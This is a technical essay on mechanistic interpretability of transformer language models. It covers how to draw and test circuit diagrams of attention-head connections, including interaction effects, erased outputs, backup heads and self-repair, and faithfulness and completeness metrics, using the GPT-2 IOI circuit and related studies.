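A strong arrow into a query and a strong arrow into a key may be two measurements of the same effect. In the simplest case, an attention score is the product of one number in the query and one in the key. If head A writes 2 into the query and head B writes 3 into the key, the score is 6. Removing either contribution reduces the score to zero, so each arrow has a measured effect of 6. The two effects sum to 12, which is twice the original score.

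Input from other components does not cure this. If the rest of the model adds 1 to both the query and the key, the results are:

| Contributions present | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| both | 3 × 4 = 12 | 0 |
| B only | 1 × 4 = 4 | 8 |
| A only | 3 × 1 = 3 | 9 |
| neither | 1 × 1 = 1 | 11 |

The separate losses sum to 17, which is 6 more than the joint loss of 11. The excess is always 2 × 3, the term in the expansion of the attention score that compares what one head wrote at the query's position with what another wrote at the key's position. Both arrows include this term. The method of Haklay and colleagues, which patches queries and keys separately, would also count it twice.

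Restoring contributions one at a time to a run that lacks them causes the opposite error. In the first example, restoring only A's 2 gives a score of zero because the key is missing, and restoring only B's 3 gives zero because the query is missing. Neither arrow appears to matter, although the two contributions together produce the whole score.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the two kinds of test can disagree for any component. The effect of replacing a head's output in a normal run equals the effect of restoring it in a counterfactual run plus an interaction with the rest of the model. They ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task by each effect. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads were among the top 26 for replacement, but only one of them, head 5.5, was among the top 26 for restoration, in 19th place, and others ranked as low as 139th. The correlation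 between the two rankings was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

Using more similar prompts reduces the interaction. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues used counterfactuals that swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92, but then none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 on the replacement test. They argue that researchers should measure interactions as information about how heads depend on one another, rather than try to eliminate them. That seems right for IOI, since removing the interaction also removes the evidence for much of the circuit.

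Two arrows into the same input can interact too. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive a formula for this. If two senders change a receiver's input by small amounts δ₁ and δ₂, then

interaction ≈ δ₁ᵀ Q δ₂

where Q contains the second derivatives of the output measure with respect to that input. The interaction vanishes at this level of approximation if the output responds in a straight line. Otherwise, a separate score for each edge cannot fully describe what the edges do together.

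It is less clear how much this matters for finding circuits. Tan and colleagues trained a network that could combine information from neighbouring edges to predict which edges belong to a circuit. Its median score on 16 unseen cases was 0.946, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.926 for a version that could not combine information. The test models are trained to carry out known programs. When 129 programs from the same source were compiled directly, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction in 99 of them. The small gain may therefore understate the value of modelling interactions in an ordinary language model.

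Other researchers score pairs or larger sets of heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) divides the joint effect of two heads into synergy, where each depends on the other, and redundancy, where one can replace the other. Across 45 pairs of IOI heads, synergy was strongest between induction and S-inhibition heads, averaging 0.383, with a redundancy of 0.003. Previous-token head 4.11 had almost no effect when tested alone but contributed in pairs. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) averages a component's effect over sets in which it interacts with others and holds certain later components at their normal values to prevent self-repair.

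For a diagram with few arrows, a simpler remedy is to measure the query and key connections both separately and together. One can then join the two arrows with a bracket labelled with the joint effect. Readers should not add up the widths of the separate arrows.

### Labels borrowed from other tasks

In the IOI sentence, the patching shows that the position of the first "John" is what matters in the arrow from induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 to the S-inhibition heads. A reader might instead expect the arrow to carry a copy of "went", because the name "induction head" suggests that the head copies a token. The heads' behavior on repeated random text also supports that expectation, since both raise the logit of the token that should come next and are among the 20 heads that contribute most to it.

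Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the role differs from the original description of induction heads, and say they did not investigate how the heads produce the position signal. They also lacked time for several checks on the weights: whether the duplicate-token heads compare tokens and copy position embeddings, and whether the induction heads copy tokens and use K-composition. The labels therefore rest mostly on attention patterns and behaviour, which are reasonable evidence of where the heads attend but weaker evidence of what they write.

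The name "S-inhibition" is also too narrow for what these heads do. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the passage, so that both names occurred twice. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". The heads seem to respond to repeated names in general, and the subject is the only repeated name in the standard prompts.

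Outside the IOI task, on repeated random tokens, most name movers write towards the correct next token, while the negative name movers write against it. The fuzzy duplicate-token head 0.10 attends mainly to the current token in ordinary web text, but it attends to the earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name.

A label is useful shorthand, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 meet the standard behavioural definition of induction heads. But a reader who infers from the label what an arrow carries may be wrong. Writing the content on the arrow, such as "position of S1", or marking it as unknown where nobody has tested it, helps prevent this mistake.

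### Outputs that later heads erase

Composition through values usually suggests that the later head passes on what it reads. It can also delete it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output b remains in a later stream vector a:

share remaining = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

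For head 0.2, the share was about 1 just after the head wrote to the stream and stayed near 1 through layer 1. After the attention heads of layer 2, it was close to 0. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of 0.2's output.

To test whether these six heads were responding to 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from their value inputs but left it in the residual stream. The share of 0.2's output that remained after layer 2's attention heads rose from 0.12 to 0.91. An arrow showing V-composition from 0.2 to these heads would therefore be correct, but without a negative sign it would suggest that they forward 0.2's output rather than removing it.

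Erasure can also create a false arrow from the early head to the output. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix to estimate its direct contribution to each logit, but it ignores later heads that cancel that output. By this method, head 0.2 favoured "bottom" over "top" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". But when Janiak and colleagues gave 0.2 unrelated text as input, the estimate stayed about the same, so the head was not using the sentence. The same happened on three other prompts they had chosen to expose the problem. The contributions of four other heads that seemed important on these prompts changed a great deal, as expected.

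Path patching would not have shown an effect for head 0.2 on these prompts, because replacing its output with a nearly identical one changes nothing. But path patching can still overstate the effect of a head whose output does vary. Suppose such a head writes 5 in some direction and later heads write −4.5, leaving 0.5. On the counterfactual prompt, the head writes 2. Path patching to the logits freezes the later heads at −4.5, so the total becomes −2.5, a change of −3. If the later heads could respond, they would write −1.8 and leave a total of 0.2, a change of only −0.3, so the direct effect is ten times the total effect.

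Janiak and colleagues recommend using varied prompts with different correct answers, and adding activation patching to measure direct and indirect effects together. They studied one head in one small model, so it is uncertain how common such strong erasure is. A quick precaution is to compute what share of the sender's output remains just before the receiver reads the stream. This is especially useful for arrows inferred from weights, because a high composition score means little if other heads have already removed that output.

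## Backup heads and connections that patching misses

A missing arrow is weak evidence that two heads do not compose. If patching a sender barely changes the answer, the receiver may not use that sender's output, it may get the same information from a second source, or a later head may compensate for the loss. Patching one sender at a time does not distinguish these cases.

### Receivers that need either sender, or both

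Take a receiver with two senders, A and B, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). Both are on in the good run, which uses the original prompt, and both are off in the bad run, which uses the counterfactual. An OR receiver is on if at least one sender is on, and an AND receiver only if both are. An adding receiver outputs the sum. One can remove A from the good run or restore it in the bad run (many papers call these "noising" and "denoising"):

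| Receiver | Good run | Good run with A removed | Bad run | Bad run with A restored | Which test finds A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | restoring |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | removing |
| adding | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | both |

The results for B are the same. For the OR receiver, removing one sender at a time misses both arrows, even though removing both senders together switches the receiver off.

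Attention heads can come close to either the AND or the OR extreme. A score that depends on a query from one head and a key from another is an AND case, as the multiplication example in the previous section showed. Softmax can produce an OR case. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and each of two senders adds 8 to the first token's score. With both senders present, the first token scores 16, the second scores 0, and the first gets nearly all the attention. Removing one sender lowers the first token's weight only to 0.9997, while removing both lowers it to 0.5. In the bad run, restoring either sender raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.9997.

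Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sorted the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task by searching for a circuit in two ways, restoring edges and removing them. They labelled an edge OR if they found it only by restoring, AND if they found it only by removing, and additive if they found it both ways. They then removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured the change in KL divergence. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive edges did much more. The single-edge results largely follow from how they sorted the edges, so the two-edge comparisons are better evidence.

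In the circuits that ACDC found, the OR edges into a receiver came almost entirely from heads with the same role, and the AND edges usually came from heads with different roles. This makes sense if heads with the same role can replace one another. How common OR edges are is less clear, because the proportions depended on the search method. ACDC found similar numbers of AND, OR and additive edges, whereas a method that learns which edges to keep found mostly additive ones.

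OR edges also make diagrams less repeatable, because the order of ACDC's tests determines which edge of a pair it keeps. Chen, Yang and colleagues compared 1,000-edge ACDC circuits from different runs on IOI. The circuits differed by about 22 more edges when the search only removed information than when it worked in both directions. Edge attribution patching should miss both edges of the pair, because it estimates the effect of removing each one while the other is still present.

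### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller connects the OR case to a problem that philosophers of causation call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so a test that removes one cause at a time implies that neither rock broke it.

Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption, in which one cause acts before another can. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the same target and Suzy's breaks it first, Billy's has nothing left to break. Similarly, the main head produces the effect in a normal run, and the backup matters only when the main head is missing. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the main cause but not the backup. That is true only if the backup is partial or the experiment prevents it from responding. Otherwise, the backup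 would fully replace the main head's effect, and ablation would miss both heads.

In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He noted that components that do the same job usually add their effects, in which case patching can find each of them. The OR edges that Chen, Yang and colleagues describe may be cases of simultaneous overdetermination, because restoring a sender's normal output works only if that output already carries the information. But a later component that makes up for a removed edge could produce the same pattern.

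### The backup name movers

After finding the three name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with averages, expecting this to reveal any similar heads they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. With the name movers still disabled, they repeated the path patching to the logits and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects. These backup name movers are almost a third of the 26 heads in the published circuit.

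The 5% figure appears to describe the full model. In the circuit alone, the same removal lowered the logit difference by 19% or 32%, depending on which of the two reported starting values is right. Components outside the circuit therefore probably also help compensate.

Some of the recovery may come from weaker suppression by the negative name movers rather than from other heads taking over. The negative name movers suppress a name that other heads are promoting, so they suppress it less when the name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that earlier work by McDougall and colleagues showed that this mechanism, called copy suppression, partly explains the backup behaviour in the IOI task.

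Should a diagram of normal operation include the backups? One answer is no, because the model reaches the right name without much help from them. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. The 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. (The negative name movers, which lower the logit difference, probably account for much of that gap.)

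One argument for including backup heads is that readers will use the diagram to predict what happens when a head is removed. From a diagram without them, a reader would conclude that disabling three heads destroys the behaviour, but 95% of the logit difference survives. Wang and colleagues also found it easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete than to show this for the full one. Four of the eight backups resemble ordinary name movers even when nothing has been removed, so they differ from the main heads only in degree.

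The best solution is to use ordinary arrows for those of the eight heads that already promote the right name in a normal run, and dashed arrows labelled "after removal of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0" for the rest. The label needs to list the removed heads because removing a different set might activate different backups.

### Self-repair outside the IOI task

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the model learns to work without them. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used factual prompts, such as asking which sport a named player plays, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts.

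In the examples shown, a later attention layer (layer 20) then contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less. For most layers and prompts, removing a layer changed the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect a larger change, since removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

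Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect with single heads and ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They define it as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the expected drop. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. Widening every arrow by a standard factor therefore can't correct the diagram for self-repair.

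Part of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from the final layer normalisation, which divides the stream by a scaling factor S. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shrinks the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This drop is less than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other head or MLP has responded. The logit difference is less vulnerable to this problem, because the same rescaling adds back only 0.07 for the IOI average of 3.56.

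Later heads and MLPs account for other parts of the repair. Some MLP neurons normally erase part of a head's output, and they erase less when the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons account for most of this effect on any one prompt, but these neurons differ between prompts.

Self-repair affects some arrows in the IOI diagram more than others. When Wang and colleagues tested direct routes to the logits, they held all other heads fixed, so backup heads could not compensate and the name movers' effects were clear. For receivers further back, the last pass of path patching recomputes everything after the receiver, so a later head can compensate and hide a real connection. A missing arrow into the S-inhibition heads is therefore weaker evidence that no connection exists than a missing arrow into the logits.

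Larger models seem to have the same problem. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues needed to steer fewer than half as many of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads once they froze the attention of the others. They did not test further whether later heads had been compensating, but either way, the number of heads that seem necessary depends on whether the others can change.

### A circuit where no single head matters much

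In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) examined a task that involves far more heads than IOI. The prompt gives example sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after complaints, and the model has to label a new sentence. They studied three small open models, including Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B.

In their account, about twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence into the residual stream at the position of its label. About ninety "reader" heads in later layers use the class of the new sentence as a query, match it against those stored classes and copy the matching label. This is K-composition, as in an induction head, except that the heads match classes instead of tokens. Another two dozen "brake" heads make the model less likely to predict the label that appeared last.

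Gao and Gao measured performance as a margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (natural-log units). A margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one. The table shows how the margin changed when they replaced heads' outputs with averages.

| Heads removed | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| the single head with the largest cost | −0.14 | −0.09 |
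| 20 readers together | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| 20 random heads | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes together | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads | +0.22 | +0.12 |

The groups clearly matter, even though the 0.14-nat drop is only about a tenth of the 1.33-nat change in Qwen's margin when the new sentence switches class.

Gao and Gao first named 67 heads in Qwen, then expanded the set to 79 and finally 189 after further searches, some of which used meaningful words as labels. With 79 heads, the circuit kept about 60% of the margin. With 189, it did better than the full model, probably because many of the omitted heads reduce the margin. These tests replaced outputs only at the last position, so they show whether the named heads can read the stored labels, but not whether those heads can store them.

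The individual effects may be small because the heads' contributions add up, rather than because the heads are backups for one another. No head in Qwen added more than 0.2 nats to the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads, which resembles the adding receiver more than the OR receiver. The readers are also not interchangeable. Removing 17 of the 20 lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels, and quadrupling the output of the other three recovered less than half of that loss. Some heads may still be backups, because Gao and Gao did not test whether single heads become necessary once others are gone.

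A diagram with a few bold arrows would misrepresent this circuit. With a cutoff of 0.1 nats, it would include the two heads that encode the class of the new sentence (individual effects of 0.14 and 0.12) but omit all the readers (at most 0.09 each). Yet when Gao and Gao patched in the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the opposite answer, the margin moved by 60% of the difference between the two prompts. The diagram should show the readers as a single node, labelled with the number of heads, their joint effect and the effect of a random group of the same size.

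This may matter more as models grow. In the Qwen3 family, the largest single reader accounted for 22% of the margin in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 15% in the 8-billion-parameter model. This evidence comes from one narrow task, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of a sparse diagram of a large model if its makers tested heads only one at a time.

### Ways to find the missing connections

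Freezing later components stops them from compensating. In Qwen, patching the two heads that encode the new sentence's class lowered the margin by 0.53 nats, and by 0.66 nats when the late MLPs were held at their normal values. The MLPs had offset about a fifth of the effect. Freezing takes little extra compute, since one normal run supplies all the values.

But freezing can also block the route a researcher wants to find. When Gao and Gao froze the inputs of the late attention heads, the readers' effect on prompts with rare words as labels shrank from −1.08 to −0.81, because some of it normally travels through those heads. Freezing can exaggerate an effect too, as with the erased outputs in the previous section. It is best to report the effect both with and without freezing, and to say what was frozen.

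Patching heads in groups finds OR connections and populations of weak heads, but trying every group is impractical because even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers can instead group heads by role, or remove the heads already found and repeat the search, as Wang and colleagues did. The result doesn't show which heads in the group matter. Researchers also need to compare it with results from random groups of the same size, because removing many heads at once can change the output regardless of what those heads do.

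Chen, Yang and colleagues recommend testing in both directions for automatic searches, and Mueller recommends it for patching in general, though it roughly doubles the number of runs. The two searches should keep about the same number of edges, or the extra edges from the larger one will look like AND or OR connections. The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found by removal alone, so the extra runs add little for someone who only wants a working circuit and are more useful for finding out which arrows are missing.

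Restoring information still misses a backup head that is inactive in the good run, because its stored output contains nothing useful. To find such a head, a researcher could remove the main heads, record what the backup then writes, and insert that output into the bad run. Mueller similarly suggests injecting strong activations into components that are normally inactive.

Applying all these tests to every missing arrow would take too long. The best candidates are arrows from senders whose role several other heads share, and arrows that the weights or attention patterns suggest but patching did not confirm. For the rest, the caption can read "no effect when patched alone", which is more accurate than "no connection".

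## Testing the connections that were drawn

Suppose a diagram shows three heads in a chain, A → B → C, but in the model A acts directly on C and B contributes nothing. To check the diagram, a researcher replaces the output of every head except A, B and C with an average. The model answers as well as before, so the circuit scores 100%. But this test leaves the connection from A to C in place, because both heads belong to the circuit. If the researcher instead cuts every connection missing from the diagram, C receives nothing from A and the score falls to zero.

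The IOI circuit could contain many errors of this kind. It has 18 heads, not counting the eight backup name movers. Given their layers and token positions, about 140 pairs of these heads could influence each other directly, but path patching supports arrows between at most 48 of those pairs. Removing the heads outside the circuit leaves all of the roughly 140 connections in place, so a good score on that test doesn't show that the arrows connect the right pairs.

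### The same circuit under different tests

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's performance. For IOI, researchers usually express it as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. Wang and colleagues reported 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this score comes from a test of nodes, although the published circuit specifies edges.

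To test edges, one builds the input to each receiver from two sums:

input = Σ (drawn senders' outputs in this run) + Σ (undrawn senders' replacement outputs)

The test replaces the values passed along undrawn edges with averages or with values from a counterfactual prompt, so information from the original prompt can reach the logits only along drawn edges. If the diagram omits the MLPs, as the IOI diagram does, the test also needs a rule for routes through them, because keeping every edge into and out of the MLPs would reconnect many pairs of heads that the diagram leaves unconnected.

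Miller and colleagues changed one feature of the original test at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| cut undrawn edges instead of removing undrawn heads | substantially higher |
| use counterfactual values instead of averages | lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| ignore the token positions in the diagram | lower |
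| compute the averages from more ABC prompts | higher |
| use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | higher |
| average the percentages for single prompts | substantially higher |

The edge test at the specified token positions matches the published diagram most closely, and its median score was well over 100%. This means that the undrawn edges, taken together, normally lower the logit difference on a typical prompt. The diagram doesn't account for this effect, so the score is not a better result than 87%.

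The last row of the table concerns the order of dividing and averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.4 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 3.9/4.1 = 95%, while averaging the two percentages, 85% and 500%, gives 293%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which is less sensitive to prompts where the model barely prefers either name. But this can hide large errors that cancel. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Reporting the average absolute gap between the model's and the circuit's logit differences on each prompt would avoid both problems.

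They found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. A circuit for completing Python documentation did much better under edge ablation when they used averages than when they used counterfactual values. Its discoverers had tested it by ablating nodes, so a different choice of method could have made them trust it more or less. In a task about which of three sports a player is known for, replacing all activations with averages reduced the model's accuracy to chance, about 33%. Counterfactual values reduced it to 0%, because they always came from a player of a different sport. A circuit that scored 40% would therefore be only slightly above the baseline in the first test but well above it in the second.

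Even the correct set of edges can depend on the ablation. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny compiled transformers, one of which calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One edge in it carries only position information, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing that information with the value from another prompt changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, but their search used values from another prompt. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the search, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly. ACDC's poor result on these models therefore came from the mismatch, not from a weakness in the search.

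### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still omit half of what the model does. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A diagram of C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. To detect such omissions, they added two criteria. Let F be the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit, and K a set of components to remove:

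faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

minimality of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

A circuit is complete if the incompleteness is small for every K inside the circuit, so that the circuit and the model behave alike when K is removed from both. In the example, removing K = C₁ leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still has C₂. A circuit is minimal if, for every component v, there is some K such that removing v makes a clear difference once K has been removed. If the diagram includes both C₁ and C₂, removing a part of C₁ has no effect while C₂ is intact, but it destroys the behaviour once C₂ has been removed.

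For the IOI circuit, the faithfulness gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, which gives the 87% figure. Completeness is harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the incompleteness was always small. They then built subsets one node at a time, choosing each addition to maximize incompleteness. They found values of up to 3.09 this way, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation.

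A search for the worst case is a severe test, and most circuits would probably do badly on it. But despite the good scores on random subsets, someone who uses the diagram to predict what happens when several heads fail together could be almost completely wrong.

Every head passed the minimality test with a score of at least 1% of the full logit difference, or about 0.04. This is a low bar, and Wang and colleagues could choose K separately for each head. For some heads, they had to choose it carefully to get a reasonable score.

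All three results concern nodes. The definitions work equally well if K and v are edges, and a diagram with arrows should satisfy them for edges.

### A sequence of tests for the arrows

The following order starts with the test that a wrong diagram is most likely to fail.

1. Cut all the undrawn edges at once and measure how much of the performance remains.
2. Restore the undrawn edges and cut each drawn edge in turn. Also cut together any edges that could replace one another, since self-repair can hide the loss of one.
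3. Cut the query, key and value inputs of each receiver separately.
4. Repeat the first test on random graphs with the same number of edges.
5. Repeat the tests on prompts that played no part in finding the circuit.

The first two tests are both necessary. A diagram with an arrow between every pair of heads passes the first test because there are no undrawn connections to cut, but most of its arrows will fail the second. In the opening example, the second test shows that the drawn arrows are wrong, since cutting A → B or B → C changes nothing, but only the first test shows that an arrow is missing.

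The first test can also be run in the other direction, by starting from the counterfactual prompt and inserting the circuit's original outputs. This version is easier to pass because, as Miller and colleagues note, information from the original prompt can then leave the circuit and travel along edges the diagram omits.

### Testing the inputs of induction heads

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a strict way to test an explanation. The researcher works out which internal values should not matter if the explanation is right, replaces them with values from other inputs, and checks whether the behaviour persists. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) applies this test to a model with two attention layers of eight heads each.

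The researchers first measured how much the two induction heads contribute. At tokens after which induction tends to help, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they fed those heads a different text. The heads therefore reduce the loss by 0.053. Each later score is the share of this reduction that the model keeps when only the claimed connections carry the original text.

The researchers tested the textbook routes into the query, key and value separately. For the values, they let the embeddings reach the value input as usual but replaced the first-layer heads' output to it with their output on another text. The score was 90%, so some first-layer heads affect the values, but not by much. The query test scored only 51%.

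The researchers then revised the account four times. As in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tests, the first revision added other first-layer heads, and the second added the last three tokens for the queries and keys. Here, though, the account included those heads through their average attention to the current or previous token. The third revision left the previous-token head entirely intact, along with three heads that attend to copies of the current token.

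The final revision is more specific about those three heads. If the current token is "Democratic", one of them attends to it and to every earlier "Democratic". In the first layer, all these copies have the same embedding, so the head's output is much the same as if it attended only to the current token. The researchers kept that simpler output for the queries and took the remainder from another text. They also returned to the second revision's treatment of the keys.

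The table gives the scores in percent, together with the product of the three separate scores.

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | Product | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| textbook | 51 | 79 | 90 | 36 | 35 |
| average attention of first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 63 | 62 |
| last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 77 | 76 |
| four heads left intact | 98 | 97 | 97 | 92 | 91 |
| copies of a token treated as the token itself | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 | 86 |

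The joint score is always within two points of the product. This makes sense for induction, which breaks if the head looks for the wrong token, fails to recognise the right one or copies the wrong content. Three inputs that each score 80% would give about 51% together, so a diagram can look well supported when each input is tested separately and still explain only about half of the behaviour.

Leaving four heads intact gave the highest score, 91%, but doesn't explain what those heads do. The final version scored 86% and is the better explanation because it describes much more of the mechanism. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the explanation ruled out.

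The textbook account's score of 35% is higher than the 28.2% that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later reported, probably because they used ordinary text instead of selected positions and did not let gains and losses cancel.

### Cutting the drawn edges in a small model

Adhikari tested the connections in a two-layer model trained on a simplified IOI task. The model has one head per layer, so only three arrows can run between the heads, one each to the second head's query, key and value inputs. Adhikari cut each connection separately by subtracting the first head's output from that input and leaving the other two unchanged.

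| Input cut | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| query | about 100% |
| value | about 93.33% |
| key | about 26.67% |

According to the paper's abstract, queries and keys are the main route between the heads, but these results suggest that queries and values are. A diagram based on the abstract would emphasise the key arrow, which is the weakest of the three, and play down the value arrow, which is one of the two strongest. The drops also add up to far more than 100%, which can happen when inputs interact.

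The drops in accuracy may not come only from losing information about the task. A model that had only lost track of which name was repeated could guess between the two names and be right half the time, so an accuracy near zero suggests that cutting the query input pushed the model towards wrong answers. Subtracting the first head's whole output is also a form of zero ablation. Replacing it instead with the head's output from a sequence with different names would show how much of the drop comes from losing information about the task.

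### Random graphs as a baseline

A circuit can score well because the task is easy to preserve, so it helps to compare it with a random graph of the same size. For edges, though, a random graph is often too weak a baseline. The IOI circuit has 1,041 of the 32,491 edges in Conmy and colleagues' graph, or 3.2%. Its main route runs from a previous-token head through an induction head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover to the logits, which takes four edges. A random selection of 1,041 edges has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing any particular route of this length, so almost any sensible diagram would beat it.

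A harder comparison keeps the circuit's heads and redraws the same number of arrows between them at random. If the redrawn graphs score nearly as well as the original, the evidence supports the choice of heads but not the arrows. For the IOI circuit, this would mean repeatedly choosing 48 of the 140 possible pairs at random while keeping the connections to the logits fixed. Each random graph should also have as many arrows into queries, into keys and into values as the original, because cutting a name mover's query does much more damage than cutting most other inputs.

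### New prompts can require new arrows

Wang and colleagues tested the full model, but not the circuit, on prompts where both names occur twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also tested the circuit, using similar prompts that add "Mary was happy" after the opening clause about the store. In another version, "Mary" occurs three times. When each name occurs twice, an algorithm that discards every repeated name would have no answer left, but GPT-2 small still ranks the right name above the other about 89% of the time.

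They ran the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit does far better than the model on the new prompts because the test itself makes the task easier for it. The diagram connects the duplicate-token and induction heads only to the second "John", so the knockout replaces their input from the second "Mary". The circuit then detects only "John" as repeated and always suppresses it, which is the wrong answer. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

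Nainani and colleagues then restored the missing connections. For prompts with two Marys, they expanded their version of the circuit from 110 edges to 120 by adding 10 edges from the second "Mary". The logit difference fell to 1.621, or 77% of the model's. For prompts with three Marys, adding 20 edges brought it to 0.974, or 79% of the model's. In both cases, the more accurate diagram performed worse because the model itself performs worse on these prompts.

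All 26 heads stayed in the circuit. Path patching on the new prompts again identified the same name movers and S-inhibition heads, and no other head had a large enough direct effect on the output to count as a name mover. This is fairly good evidence that the model reuses the heads. The list of added edges is less certain, because the researchers started from the old circuit and tried restoring paths from particular words. About a fifth of the model's logit difference is still missing, and other edges may account for it.

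The extra arrows don't mean that the original diagram was wrong about the prompts it was built for, because those prompts contain no second "Mary" for an arrow to start from. But a faithfulness score far above 1 on a new kind of prompt is a sign that the diagram is missing arrows.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention on another task

If an arrow describes something general about the model, it should help predict what happens on a different task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, using the Colored Objects task and GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask what colour the pencil is. The model always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

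Merullo and colleagues first reproduced the IOI circuit in this model, then used path patching to find a circuit for Colored Objects. With a cutoff at the 2% most important heads, the two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. The circuits differ mainly in what steers the mover heads, which copy the answer. In IOI, inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, "content gatherer" heads collect information about the object being asked about and steer the mover heads towards its colour. To check the content gatherers, they blocked those heads' attention to the question, and accuracy fell to 35%, about chance. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

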